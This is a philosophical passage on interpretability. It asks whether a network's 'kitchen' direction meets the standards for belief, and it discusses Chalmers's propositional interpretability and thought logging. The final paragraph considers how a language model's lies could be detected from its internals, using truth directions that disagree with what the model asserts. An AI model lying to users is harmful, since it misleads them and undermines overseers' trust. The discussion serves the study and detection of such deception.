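The same standards can apply to the room network, although K isn't a mark on sentences. K is accurate if it picks out the kitchens in the training data. The mistake about the living room doesn't disqualify it, because the standard doesn't require accuracy everywhere. K also meets the standard of use if replacing its activations with those for a bathroom changes the completed description to match.

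Coherence is more of a problem, because Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like representation to cover logical combinations such as "A and B". Suppose the window and drapes outputs are both 0.5. Training with cross-entropy moves an output towards the proportion of similar rooms that have the item, so we can read each output as a degree of belief. The probability that the room has both could then be anything from 0 to 0.5. It should be near 0.5, because windows and drapes usually go together, but no output unit represents the combination. If a researcher multiplied the two outputs and got 0.25, the error would come from her treating the items as independent, not from the network.

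The network also has no clear way to represent that a room is *not* a kitchen. K is absent when the input describes a bathroom, and it may also be absent when the only input is that the room has a ceiling. A person would deny that the first room is a kitchen and have no opinion about the second.

K also fails on uniformity, because each content needs its own decoder. The direction for kitchens, for example, doesn't show whether the room is large. This failure matters less, since uniformity is largely for the researcher's convenience. Network A has almost the opposite strengths. Its single output unit marks every proposition as true or false, whatever the subject, but nothing in the network uses the mark.

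We can therefore reasonably say that K represents the room as a kitchen and guides what the network fills in. Calling this a belief suggests more, in particular that the network could also deny that the room is a kitchen or leave the question open.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave undecided whether beliefs must also be stable over time. This matters because in the chakras conversation the model reversed its answers on one subject within a single exchange. Sturgeon and colleagues had a model defend a claim against an objection and reason from it, which is a start on measuring this kind of stability.

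### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to tell us what it believes. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know the whole proposition, we don't know whether the system believes it, has it as a goal or is only supposing it. Chalmers therefore calls for propositional interpretability, which explains a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. His long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

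He traces this project to the "radical interpretation" of the 1970s. David Lewis asked how one could work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him, while Donald Davidson's interpreter had only facts about behaviour. Researchers with a model's weights and activations are much closer to the situation Lewis described.

A log for the school kitchen might record that the network judges the room to be a kitchen and is 94% confident that it has a refrigerator. But this entry is possible only because someone has already found K. A probe detects the property that researchers trained it to detect, so a log built from probes would omit every proposition that nobody had thought of. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of propositions in advance, but it mostly finds concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't show how they fit together. Williams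 and colleagues raise the related question of how vehicles that represent objects and properties combine into vehicles that represent facts.

Chalmers also sees difficulties with the attitudes themselves. The concepts of belief and desire may be too crude to explain AI systems well, as Patricia and Paul Churchland have argued they are for explaining people, and researchers may have to develop more precise ones. Beliefs are also usually understood as mental states, so ascribing one to an AI system presupposes that the system has a mind, which is highly controversial. Chalmers therefore speaks of generalised propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind or sentence-like contents. A mouse's map-like representation of places would count, and so would the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. He accepts that defining the conditions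 for having such attitudes will take work.

The thermostat's reading and setting are both about temperature, but they have different roles, and the heating comes on because the reading is below the setting. In the room network, by contrast, K has only one role, so nothing inside the network distinguishes believing that the room is a kitchen from wanting it to be one. In Chalmers's broad sense, the network could still have a model of the room.

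The difference between attitudes matters in practice when a language model tells a user something false. The model may be mistaken, playing a part or lying, and it is lying only if it believes otherwise. For Williams and colleagues, one of the philosophical problems in detecting deception from a model's internals is whether frontier models have the cognitive states required for lying. One sign of a lie would be a truth direction that classified a sentence as false while the model asserted it. This evidence would be weak unless the direction also met the standards of coherence and use, because the probe might only have detected that most people would reject the sentence.
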